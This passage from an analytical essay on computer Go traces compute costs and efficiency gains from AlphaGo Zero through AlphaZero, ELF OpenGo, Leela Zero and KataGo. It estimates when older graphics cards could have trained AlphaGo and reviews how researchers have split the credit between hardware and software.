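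But tree search still raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185, a gain of 2,130 points. In the October 2015 tests, search, rollouts and the value network together had added 1,373 points to the rating of AlphaGo's policy network. Games between related programs may exaggerate such gains, but there is no sign here that better networks had made search less useful.

MCTS also gave the network much of its own strength, since the network had learned its moves by copying the search. By 2017 a program could perhaps have beaten a professional without searching during the game, but DeepMind had used billions of searches to train it.

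### AlphaZero and the eightfold saving

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more general version called AlphaZero. DeepMind trained it separately for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, using the same settings except for the amount of random variation in its moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and a leading shogi program in less than two.

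DeepMind trained AlphaZero on Go with 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. After 8 hours, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 34 hours and 21 million games, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetry, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every training position. It also skipped the 400-game test and updated a single network continuously.

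Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the computation to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. They took an earlier estimate that AlphaZero's complete training run required 4.4 times less computation. AlphaZero had drawn level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the saving was

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8.

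Judging by the published game counts, this is probably too high. AlphaZero matched the three-day version, which had played 4.9 million games at 1,600 simulations per move. AlphaZero played 21 million games at 800 simulations per move, with a network of the same size. If the games were equally long, AlphaZero ran its network about twice as often in total, and about 1.2 times as often by the time it matched the three-day version. The 40-day run did need five or six times as much computation as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero never became as strong as the version that run produced. The estimate appears to combine the computation used in the 40-day run with the strength of the three-day version.

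AlphaZero's advantage probably came from keeping its chips busier. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks for 12 hours, one by each method, and the one trained by AlphaZero's method won all 100 games between them. They attributed the result to that method's continuous updates, which let games and training run without waiting for each other.

Hernandez and Brown have much better evidence for image recognition, where they could retrain the networks themselves. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. They did not have enough information to make the same comparison for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

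### Replications by Facebook and by volunteers

DeepMind did not release its code or its trained networks, so other groups had to rebuild the method from the papers. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, used code from Darkforest and followed AlphaZero closely. Tian and colleagues ran it on 2,000 V100 GPUs and used eight more to train the network. They judged it superhuman after 9 days and continued for about another week, by which point it had played about 20 million games in total.

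An early version had already played four of the world's top 30 professionals in 2018, five games each, and won all 20 games. It ran on a single GPU and took up to 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had no time limit. Playing well enough to beat top professionals no longer required a cluster, although training the program still did.

The experiments also showed how much search still mattered, as doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo points even for the final network. One reason may be that the network never fully learned ladders, which human beginners understand after a few examples. A ladder can cross the whole board, and its outcome may depend on one distant stone. AlphaGo had received information about ladder outcomes in its input.

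*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Leela Zero as an open-source program trained on GPU time donated by volunteers. In April 2018 it lost 980 of 998 games to the early version of ELF OpenGo. After several years of training, with some help from ELF's games, its last networks were clearly stronger than ELF's final one. Volunteers could therefore replace the data centre, given enough time, but only after DeepMind had shown that the method worked.

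### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

David Wu at Jane Street, a trading firm, achieved the largest documented reduction in computation for Go. He trained his program KataGo from random play on about 27 V100 GPUs, as described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). After 19 days it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, winning between 60% and 64% of the games in three 400-game matches.

| Program | Self-play games | Chips playing the games | Time | Total |
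|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 21 million | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 | 4.2 million | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

The ELF figure covers training only up to the network Facebook chose as final, shortly before the run ended. KataGo used about a fiftieth of that computation on the same type of GPU. To find out why, Wu trained more copies of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time, and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

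| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and the owner of every point | 1.65 times as long |
| Global pooling | 1.60 |
| Liberties, ladders and other Go knowledge | 1.55 |
| Varying the size of the search | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves | 1.25 |

A record of who owned each point shows the network which part of the board it misjudged, which the result alone cannot do.

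Global pooling calculates the average and maximum of a filter's output over the whole board and makes both available at every point, so a network can take distant stones into account without passing information through many layers.

Varying the size of the search resolves a conflict between the network's two tasks. The network needs many finished games to learn who will win, even if the play is slightly worse, but to learn better moves it needs searches large enough to improve on its first choice. KataGo began by running 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. It recorded only the positions with large searches for training. For the same computation, this produces 2.7 times as many games as running 600 simulations on every move, with only a third fewer large-search positions.

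Most unusual moves that the search tries turn out to be bad, but AlphaZero still trained its network to copy the simulations spent on them. KataGo forces its search to spend enough simulations on such moves to test them properly, then subtracts the extra simulations from the training target unless the move proved good.

Multiplying the six factors gives about 9, not 50. Wu suspected that this understates the techniques' value, since some of them were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended, and thought software differences probably explained some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation as its final one, while ELF OpenGo used a full-sized network from the beginning.

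ELF was not a very efficient baseline either, since Tian and colleagues thought that half as much training might have produced similar strength. KataGo used about a tenth as much computation as Leela Zero. One programmer with fewer than 30 GPUs had done what had recently taken a large company or a community of volunteers.

None of the six techniques requires a newer chip, and three had been used before. Schraudolph and colleagues had trained a network to predict the owner of every point in 1994. Maddison's network and AlphaGo had used liberties and ladders as inputs, and Darkforest had predicted the opponent's reply in 2015. Together these three account for a factor of about 3.3 out of the 9. Better methods, some of them already published, could therefore have replaced part of the hardware that seemed necessary in 2016.

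The fiftyfold saving applies to learning from scratch, which AlphaGo did not do, so it does not show that DeepMind could have built AlphaGo with a fiftieth of its computing power. AlphaGo's training had already benefited from human games and from Go knowledge in the input. Finding better methods also takes computation. Wu reported ten shortened runs, which together would have used about 540 GPU-days if each had as many GPUs as the main run. That is slightly more than the main run's 513 GPU-days, and it leaves out any earlier experiments.

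Wu put the networks from the shortened runs at about the strength of a human professional, after roughly 54 GPU-days on the same assumption. Other people had used the code to reach strong or top amateur level in days on a single GPU. The runs with much larger totals in the table produced programs well beyond the strength needed to beat Fan Hui.

### Exchanging training for search

AlphaGo Zero needed fewer chips during play than AlphaGo but much more computation in training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between the two in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple enough for the game to run entirely on a GPU, and a conventional program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gives a fixed standard for comparison.

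Jones trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In the range where programs were improving steadily, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

The networks used 64 simulations per move in training, but Jones also tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the playing compute to be just as strong, until the search examined only one position.

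The result surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take less compute through search than through training. A search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all the positions it might meet. But a program has to search on every move, while it only needs to be trained once.

If a similar trade-off holds in Go, a team with slow chips could train for longer and search less within the time limits of a match. The drop from 48 TPUs to 4 fits this pattern, although AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. The ratio may well be different, since Go is larger and has more complicated tactics than Hex on a 9×9 board.

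The trade-off between compute used in training and compute used during play depends partly on the size of the network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) tested AlphaZero's method on two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found that the best way to use a fixed amount of training compute was to train a large network and stop long before it had finished improving. If the same rule applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger for the same training compute with networks up to a hundred times larger. Such networks would have been much slower in a match, so DeepMind may have been sensible to choose a smaller one, even if it made training less efficient.

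Training for all of these Hex experiments took about 500 GPU-hours on consumer cards, and an agent could learn perfect 9×9 play on one card in under three hours. By 2021 an individual could study questions about training and search that only a few companies could have investigated in 2017.

### Stronger programs and smaller budgets

KataGo's developers used its training efficiency to make the program stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest Go program available to the public. It reports that the newest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days, about 29 times as long as the 2019 version but little more than half of what ELF OpenGo had used. The same paper describes KataGo as several orders of magnitude more efficient to train than ELF, a larger gain than the factor of 50 that Wu measured.

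Despite its strength and extensive training, KataGo could still misjudge positions that ordinary opponents would rarely produce. In the 2022 paper, opponents trained specifically to exploit its mistakes beat it.

Other people have worked with much smaller budgets. Plaat expects students without a large data centre to be able to write a complete self-learning program by the end of his book. One of the book's examples, AlphaZero General, came from a course project and plays small games such as 6×6 Othello, which are far simpler than full-board Go. Plaat says its code takes about an afternoon to understand.

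*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for training a chess program with limited computing power. It examines further ways to avoid wasted work, such as ending a search early, starting games from stored positions and sharing results between move orders that lead to the same position. It cautions that KataGo's division of effort may not suit chess. Go games are long and each gives only one result, so finishing more of them is especially valuable, while a chess program may gain more from running a large search on more positions.

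## How early the hardware would have sufficed

A team in 2010 could not have copied KataGo, because several of its methods did not yet exist. A fairer test of older hardware uses the same networks, amount of training and search as AlphaGo. DeepMind never published AlphaGo's total computation in FLOPs, but the size of the networks and the length of the training runs are enough to calculate it. The result applies only to the version that beat Fan Hui, because DeepMind has not said how much training the version that beat Lee Sedol received.

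### The arithmetic in AlphaGo's training

A convolutional layer multiplies and adds at each of the board's 361 points. The number of multiply-adds in one layer is

361 × (filter width)² × (input grids) × (filters).

The policy network's first layer applied 192 filters of 5×5 points to 48 input grids of 361 points each. That takes 361 × 25 × 48 × 192, or 83 million, multiply-adds. Each of the next eleven layers applied 192 filters of 3×3 points to the previous layer's 192 grids, which takes 361 × 9 × 192 × 192, or 120 million. The last layer adds almost nothing, so one run of the network takes about 1.4 billion multiply-adds.

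A multiply-add is two operations, so each run of the network takes 2.8 billion FLOPs. Training on a position takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it, because the computer also has to send the error back through the layers and calculate the change to each weight. Each training position therefore took about 8.4 billion FLOPs. The value network had nearly the same layers, so its figure is about the same.

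The length of the self-play games is the remaining unknown, so the table uses an assumed 250 moves per game. Only one of the two players was learning in the run that improved the policy network, so training used half of the moves.

| Stage | Amount | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human moves | 5.4 billion training positions | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| Improving by self-play | 1.28 million games | 0.2 × 10^19 |
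| Generating the value network's data | 30 million games | 2.1 × 10^19 |
| Predicting the winner | 1.6 billion training positions | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Total | | 8.2 × 10^19 |

The assumed game length has little effect on the total, which would be 7.3 × 10^19 with 150 moves per game and 9.1 × 10^19 with 350.

More than half of the computation went into imitating human players, and much of that was probably unnecessary. DeepMind's network made about 190 passes through its 28.4 million training positions. Maddison's 2014 network made the equivalent of 28 passes and predicted expert moves almost as well. With 28 passes, AlphaGo would have needed about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOPs in total.

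### Why GPU time gives a higher figure

Researchers often estimate training compute from the hardware instead. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, multiplies the GPU time by the GPU's rated speed, then by the share of that speed the program is likely to reach, typically 30% to 50%. DeepMind did not name its GPUs, but the K40, a data-centre model from late 2013, is a reasonable guess. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives the K40's rated speed as 4.2 trillion FLOPs per second. At that speed, the 1,450 GPU-days of AlphaGo's three main training runs come to between 1.6 × 10^20 and 2.6 × 10^20 FLOPs. Counting the operations in the same three runs gives only 6.1 × 10^19, about a third as many.

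The gap disappears if DeepMind's GPUs ran well below the assumed share of their rated speed. Dividing each run's operations by its GPU time gives 0.50 trillion FLOPs per second for imitation, 0.41 trillion for self-play and 0.44 trillion for the value network. These figures are close even though the runs were very different, which suggests that the operation count is about right and that each GPU reached 10% to 12% of a K40's rated speed. Small batches may explain the low speed. In the imitation run, each GPU handled 16 positions at a time, too few to keep all its processors busy, and it also had to exchange weights with 49 other GPUs.

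Clark and Storkey did no better with a single card. The size of their network and its four days of training imply that their GTX 780 reached about 0.4 trillion FLOPs per second, roughly a tenth of its rated speed. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton achieved a higher share with their 2012 image-recognition network, which they trained in five to six days on two GTX 580s. OpenAI calculated that the training took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOPs, so each card reached about 0.49 trillion FLOPs per second, or 31% of its rated speed. DeepMind in 2015 therefore got no more useful work out of each GPU than Krizhevsky had got from a consumer card that went on sale in 2010.

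### Graphics cards from 2006 to 2015

Training AlphaGo took about as much compute as training AlexNet, Krizhevsky's 2012 network, 175 times. Fifty GTX 580s running as efficiently as the two he used would have needed about 38 days to train AlphaGo.

The next table repeats this calculation for leading Nvidia consumer cards. Release dates and launch prices are Nvidia's. The rated speeds of the GTX 580, Titan Black and Titan X are from OpenAI. The others are calculated from Nvidia's specifications by multiplying the number of processors by the clock rate and then by two. For the two oldest cards, this formula gives a lower speed than Nvidia advertised, because Nvidia counted an extra multiplication that a neural network can rarely use. The last two columns show how long 50 cards would take to do AlphaGo's whole training at 10% and 30% of their rated speed.

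| Card | Release | Price | Trillion FLOPs per second | Days at 10% | Days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX | November 2006 | $599 | 0.35 | 549 | 183 |
| GTX 280 | June 2008 | $649 | 0.62 | 305 | 102 |
| GTX 480 | March 2010 | $499 | 1.34 | 141 | 47 |
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | $499 | 1.58 | 120 | 40 |
| GTX 680 | March 2012 | $499 | 3.09 | 61 | 20 |
| Titan Black | February 2014 | $999 | 5.1 | 37 | 12 |
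| Titan X | March 2015 | $999 | 6.0 | 32 | 11 |

A reasonable middle estimate of the GTX 580's actual speed is 0.3 trillion FLOPs per second, about a fifth of its rated speed. At that speed, fifty cards, costing about $25,000, would have taken 63 days. The computers to hold them might have cost about another $25,000. At the same efficiency, cards from 2008 would have needed five months and cards from 2006 nine months.

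These dates could be wrong by several years. The rated speed of the fastest card in the table doubled about every two years, so if the operation count were three times too low, the same budget would have sufficed about three years later than stated. OpenAI aims for its own counts to be right within a factor of three, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expect most of the counts in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to be right within a factor of about two. The count for AlphaGo should be at least as accurate, since DeepMind published the layers, batch sizes and number of steps.

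Before programmable GPUs, computers were too slow to train AlphaGo in a practical amount of time. In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world's fastest supercomputer was ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories. It ran at about 1 trillion FLOPs per second. Even at full speed, it would have needed more than two and a half years to train AlphaGo once.

### Computation during a game

A finished program also has to choose its moves in time. With two GPUs and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated only 170 points below Fan Hui. It could run its networks about 1,330 times in those two seconds, which means each GPU was doing 0.93 trillion FLOPs per second, or 22% of a K40's rated speed.

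The formal games against Fan Hui allowed far more than two seconds per move. Each player had an hour, enough for 120 moves at 30 seconds each, and then 30 seconds per move in overtime. If older cards also reached 22% of their rated speed, two GTX 580s could have made the same 1,330 runs in a little over 5 seconds, two GTX 280s in 14 seconds and two 8800 GTXs in 24 seconds.

With the full 30 seconds per move, two GTX 580s could have run the networks more times than DeepMind's eight-GPU machine did in two seconds, and that machine was about as strong as Fan Hui. In 2006, eight 8800 GTXs, for about $4,800, could have done nearly the same, though they would have had to be spread across several machines.

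The rollouts and the search tree ran on 48 CPUs. Two seconds on 48 CPUs is 96 seconds of processor time, which about three processors can supply in 30 seconds. Even if processors in 2008 were half as fast, seven would have been enough. MoGo was using 640 cores in 2009, and Fuego was using 56 in 2010.

Playing at this level was therefore less demanding than training. With the two networks already trained, a program running on a few graphics cards from 2006 to 2008 could have played a close match with a professional. Winning comfortably would have taken more cards or a better program, as it did for DeepMind.

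### Allowing for failed experiments

A project also uses computation on networks that fail, tests of different designs and games between versions. Sevilla and colleagues exclude this computation from their database, which covers only final training runs, and the figure of 8.2 × 10^19 doesn't include it either.

Estimates for other projects suggest how much experiments might add to the cost of a final training run. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero's final run at about $3 million and its total computation, including earlier experiments, at $3 million to $10 million, so the experiments may have roughly tripled the cost at most. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs make up less than half of more recent AI developers' R&D compute spending.

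AlphaGo's own overhead may have been larger, because its team was still working out the method. DeepMind has not published the figure, but if the team had kept 100 GPUs busy for all ten months between the first trial with tree search and the match against Fan Hui, it would have used 30,000 GPU-days, about 15 times what the successful training needed. A tenfold overhead is therefore plausible for a skilled team, and a hundredfold overhead allows for a team that makes many more mistakes.

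The table shows how many cards a team would have needed to do all this work in two years if each card ran at a fifth of its rated speed.

| Card | Cards for a tenfold overhead | Price | Cards for a hundredfold overhead | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX, 2006 | 188 | $113,000 | 1,881 | $1.1 million |
| GTX 280, 2008 | 105 | $68,000 | 1,045 | $680,000 |
| GTX 580, 2010 | 41 | $21,000 | 411 | $205,000 |
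| GTX 680, 2012 | 21 | $10,500 | 210 | $105,000 |
| Titan X, 2015 | 11 | $11,000 | 108 | $108,000 |

With a tenfold overhead, a university group could have afforded the cards by the end of 2010. With a hundredfold overhead, it would have needed an unusually large grant, but a company could have bought them for about the cost of one or two engineers for a year. The price alone would not have stopped a large company even in 2006.

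More money lets a team run more experiments at once, but the team still has to wait for one result before it can plan the next. On 50 cards from 2006, a complete training run would have taken most of a year, and a researcher who then discovered that the value network had memorised its games would have lost much of that year. By 2010, a run would have taken about two months.

### Software, memory and the number of cards

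The calculation for 2006 also assumes software that hardly existed. Until Nvidia released its programming system CUDA in 2007, a programmer who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics generally had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on using GPUs for machine learning, and convolutional networks that researchers trained on GPUs in 2006. By 2010 and 2011 several groups had trained large or deep networks on GPUs. But OpenAI describes the use of GPUs in machine learning as uncommon before 2012, and a Go programmer would have had to write most of the code. For the cards of 2006 and 2008, the slower column in the table of training times is probably more realistic.

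Using 50 cards on one network was harder still. According to OpenAI, software for training on many GPUs was uncommon even from 2012 to 2014, and most of the large results in those years used one to eight GPUs. Eight GTX 580s running at a fifth of their rated speed would have needed just over a year for AlphaGo's full training. Cutting the passes through the human games from 190 to 28 would have reduced that to about six and a half months. The self-play games make up half of that shorter total, and separate machines can play them while exchanging only the results. A team in 2010 could therefore have managed without DeepMind's software for large-scale training, though it would have learned from its experiments much more slowly.

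A company with a large data centre did not strictly need GPUs. One core of a fast desktop processor from 2006 could perform about 23 billion FLOPs per second. At the 17% efficiency that OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, AlphaGo's training would have taken about 650 years on one core, or four months on 2,000. Again, the self-play games would have been the easy part. DistBelief could have handled the rest of the training, but Google developed it only around 2011 and 2012.

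Training the policy network would have fit in the memory of an 8800 GTX, which had 768 megabytes. The network had about 3.9 million weights, which take up 16 megabytes. Training also requires storing the output of every layer, which takes about 3.3 megabytes per position, or 53 for a batch of 16. With the corrections and some working space, the total stays below about 200 megabytes. The 2012 image-recognition network had about 15 times as many weights and was much harder to fit into memory. AlphaGo's networks were small but took a lot of computation to run, because they applied the same few weights at every point of the board.

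### The advantage of hindsight

All these figures are for a team that already knows what to build. In 2010 nobody knew that a network of this size would predict moves as well as a strong amateur, or that a value network needed millions of separate games. The overhead allows for failed attempts at a known goal, but having more GPUs would not have guaranteed that anyone pursued that goal.

A training run as large as AlphaGo's would also have looked strange in 2009. The largest machine-learning runs that year used about 6 × 10^16 FLOPs, going by the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting systems. AlphaGo's training used about 1,400 times as much. A researcher asking for 50 GPUs for two months would have had no comparable result to cite.

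AlphaGo's training was still unusually large for 2015, taking nearly 30 times the computation of a typical notable system, according to the same paper's trend line. Sevilla and colleagues see AlphaGo as the start of a new group of very large training runs, which they attribute to the budgets of large companies, though they are not confident that these runs form a separate trend. Epoch AI has also tentatively suggested that its records for 2010 to 2018 reflect a "compute overhang", in which experiments were small compared with the computing power available. The calculation for Go fits that suggestion, since a company could have bought enough hardware for the whole project, including a great many failures, from about 2010, roughly five years before any did.

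Hindsight affects the estimate in both directions. A team that started in 2010 would have had a strong reason to reduce the computation it needed, and might have found some of the efficiencies that later programs achieved but that DeepMind had little need to look for.

### A chess champion on a 486

A similar comparison has been tested in chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 486 personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level in 1997 with a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions per second.

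Deep Blue's designers had expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. By that rule, a program on a computer 1,000 times slower would need at least 600 points from better software to compensate. Thompson and colleagues found a similar gain among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. They also note that old chess programs play much better on modern computers. Faster hardware clearly made chess programs stronger, but it was not the only way to reach the champion's level.

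The 486 result covers only the computation during a game. Programmers improved modern chess programs over many years by running enormous numbers of test games on much faster machines, which a programmer in 1994 could not have done on a 486. Similarly, a handful of cards from 2006 could have run AlphaGo's finished networks. Counting the computation needed to train them, with a tenfold allowance for experiments, moves the date for a university group to about 2010.

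## 2016 to 2026: how researchers have divided the credit

Researchers disagree about what explains AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs, partly because they compare AlphaGo with different things. Several have attributed much of the lead to its hardware, although a company could have bought enough computing power for AlphaGo years before DeepMind began. Others have treated the lead as evidence that a simple idea can transform a field very quickly.

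### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, one expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) called it a bigger advance in AI methods than Deep Blue. The expert also described AlphaGo as the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, but Maddison and colleagues had already built such a hybrid in 2014.

In the weeks before the match with Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage, who studied the pace of AI progress, made a detailed case for being less impressed by AlphaGo. He argued that a field can have several records at once, each for a different level of resources. A very small team built Crazy Stone with modest hardware, whereas more than a dozen leading researchers built AlphaGo with a data centre, which nobody had tried before. Comparing the two programs therefore mixes the effect of new methods with the effects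 of more hardware, data and effort.

Brundage pointed to DeepMind's scaling test, in which the same program ranged from about 2,200 Elo points (amateur strength) to well over 3,000 (professional strength) depending on its hardware. On equal hardware, AlphaGo's gain over earlier programs was probably real but much smaller. Sarah Constantin repeated the argument a year later in *Performance Trends in AI* (2017).

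The scaling test is weaker evidence than it looks. More than half of that range came from adding a second GPU, and with two GPUs AlphaGo was already far ahead of Crazy Stone. Brundage also wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen run on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, but Richard Segal's experiments with Fuego suggest that thousands of processor threads would have added little to a program that judged positions by rollouts.

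Brundage's second adjustment was for data. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of KGS games, and nobody could tell how much it depended on them until 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do without human games. However, learning from scratch took far more computation than AlphaGo had used. The KGS games can't explain DeepMind's lead over other teams, since Clark and Storkey had used them too.

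The adjustment for effort is more persuasive. Brundage put the team at 15 to 20 people, which made the project closer in scale to Deep Blue than to any earlier Go program. Progress is less surprising when many talented people work on a problem. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari program to Go and got the same result. But this adjustment only changes how surprised people should have been and doesn't explain what made the program strong. DeepMind's effort produced two networks that added 1,433 points on a fixed set of chips.

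Brundage also doubted that the same methods could have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier. This is clearly right for 1996 but less certain for 2006, because a rich company could have afforded the graphics cards by then, though it would have had to write most of the software. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, faster machines might have taken the same methods from amateur to superhuman play in one step. The size of a jump therefore depends partly on how long people waited before trying.

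### Subtracting the contribution of hardware

Two years before AlphaGo's first win over a professional, Grace estimated how much of the progress in Go came from hardware. Grace took the total improvement, subtracted what faster computers should have contributed, and attributed the rest to software. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range. Grace concluded that hardware accounted for around half of the progress.

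Hardware's share of the progress depends heavily on how many points a stone is worth. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware contributes about 50 points a year. That is half of the progress if a stone is worth 100 points, but only about a fifth if it is worth 230, the figure DeepMind used for one amateur dan. Programmers who moved to larger machines gained more than 50 points a year from hardware, and Grace noted that they tended to use their best hardware for important competitions.

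The average also hides very uneven progress. In the challenge games attached to the Ing Cup, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another time it did not change for three years. Some of this unevenness came from the rules, which allowed progress only in steps of two stones.

A more basic difficulty is that hardware and software do not contribute separately. Hand-written programs gained very little when computers became a hundred times faster, while MCTS programs could use extra processors to play better. Subtracting hardware's contribution leaves MCTS credited to software, even though MCTS also made all later hardware more useful. Neural networks likewise made GPUs more useful. The remainder also includes factors that are neither hardware nor software, such as larger collections of games and more programmers.

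### A regression on computing power

Thompson and colleagues took a statistical approach. They collected 104 observations of Go programs since 1990, with a strength and a hardware speed for each, and fitted a straight line:

Elo = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(computing power),

where computing power is in billions of FLOPs per second. By this formula, a program gains 246 points from a tenfold increase in computing power, or 74 from a doubling. Differences in computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess.

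The 49% figure measures how closely the results follow the line, not hardware's share of the progress. The results do not follow the line very closely, with a typical error of almost 400 points. A gap that large between two programs on equally fast machines would make the stronger one the favorite by about 10 to 1.

Computing power and strength also both rose over time, so the line's slope includes the effect of anything else that improved along with computing power, including MCTS and neural networks. In the paper's data, Go programs gained 84 points a year on average and their computing power grew tenfold about every 3.4 years, which works out to about 290 points for each tenfold increase. A regression could therefore produce a figure near 246 even if better software had caused most of the improvement.

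Thompson and colleagues recognised the problem, but argue that experts in these fields have shown by experiment that computing power improves results, and that nobody would have spent so much on hardware otherwise. They also ran a regression on the changes from one observation to the next, which removes any steady trend. The estimate fell only slightly, to 209 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the regression explained 24% of the variation.

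That second regression cannot show whether steady improvement in software contributed almost nothing or enough to explain the whole trend. It estimates that programs gained 1.45 points per step that changes in computing power did not account for, but the standard error is 35 points, and the total gain averages only about 24 points per step over the 103 steps. The regression also does not solve the problem that teams with the largest computers, such as DeepMind, often had the best software too.

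Experiments on single programs are better evidence, because the software stays the same. MCTS programs gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle of their range, and AlphaGo gained about 54 per doubling when DeepMind moved it from eight GPUs to its largest cluster. The regression's 74 falls between these results, so it is believable as an average effect of faster hardware, but it does not show how much of the historical progress came from hardware.

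The regression also counts only the computing power a program used during play. AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, even though it played on 4 TPUs instead of 48. The regression leaves out the computation DeepMind used to train it.

Thompson and colleagues probably also misstate the growth in computing power. They write that it rose about a hundred billion-fold after 1990 and doubled every year, but thirty yearly doublings give a factor of only about one billion. Elsewhere they give 390 million, which is much closer to what their fitted growth rate of 95% a year implies.

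The formula can settle little about AlphaGo. On eight GPUs, AlphaGo was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that lead would have required 10^(961/246), or about 8,000, times as much computing power as Crazy Stone had. If DeepMind used K40s, its eight GPUs ran at about 34 trillion FLOPs per second. An eight-thousandth of that is less than a fifth of the speed of one 2006 processor core, and Crazy Stone certainly had more than that. By this calculation, hardware explains only part of the lead.

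But the two Elo scales differ. DeepMind's comes mostly from games between programs. Thompson and colleagues inferred most programs' strengths from the ranks of their human opponents and the handicaps those opponents gave, using a European Go Federation conversion. The federation's ratings normally place amateur ranks 100 points apart, while DeepMind equated one dan with 230 points. AlphaGo's lead of 961 points on DeepMind's scale, or about 4.2 dan, would then be only 418 points on the federation's, and gaining those would take about 50 times as much computing power. Eight GPUs could easily have had that advantage over a desktop computer, so hardware might explain the whole lead.

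DeepMind's component tests avoid this problem because every version ran on the same machine. Without its networks, the program was weaker than Crazy Stone even though the machine had eight GPUs, which only the networks used.

Much of the credit given to computing power for AlphaGo belongs to an organisation's willingness to pay for it. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of Go hardware peaked twice, in 2008 when MoGo moved to supercomputers and again when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest AI experiments in general was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, assuming that computation grew about ninefold a year while the amount a dollar could buy grew tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Under those assumptions, larger budgets would account for roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of the growth in computation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

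### Computation and human knowledge

Rich Sutton, whom David Silver had asked to supervise his PhD on computer Go, saw the result as part of a much longer pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI programs, which helps at first but then stops helping and can even obstruct progress. Methods that can use ever more computation eventually overtake these programs, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to benefit from more computation without limit.

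Sutton argues that enormous efforts to avoid search in Go by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programmers applied search effectively at scale. He also considered learning a value function by self-play important. The history of Go programs fits this account well. MCTS replaced hand-written rules, and AlphaGo Zero then did without human games and hand-written descriptions of liberties and ladders.

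The pattern is less helpful for explaining the date. Sutton notes that Go followed chess by 20 years but does not explain why the delay was 20 years rather than 10. Human knowledge was also still very useful. Hand-written patterns improved MoGo in 2006 more than a twelvefold increase in thinking time did, and human games let DeepMind produce a strong program sooner in 2015. Sutton accepts that knowledge helps in the short term, and the date of a first win depends on what works in the short term.

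The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that modern methods still need a great deal of human ingenuity, which has moved into the design of networks and training procedures. For example, a convolutional network can recognise an object anywhere in an image because people designed it to. A network that had to learn this for itself would need far more computation.

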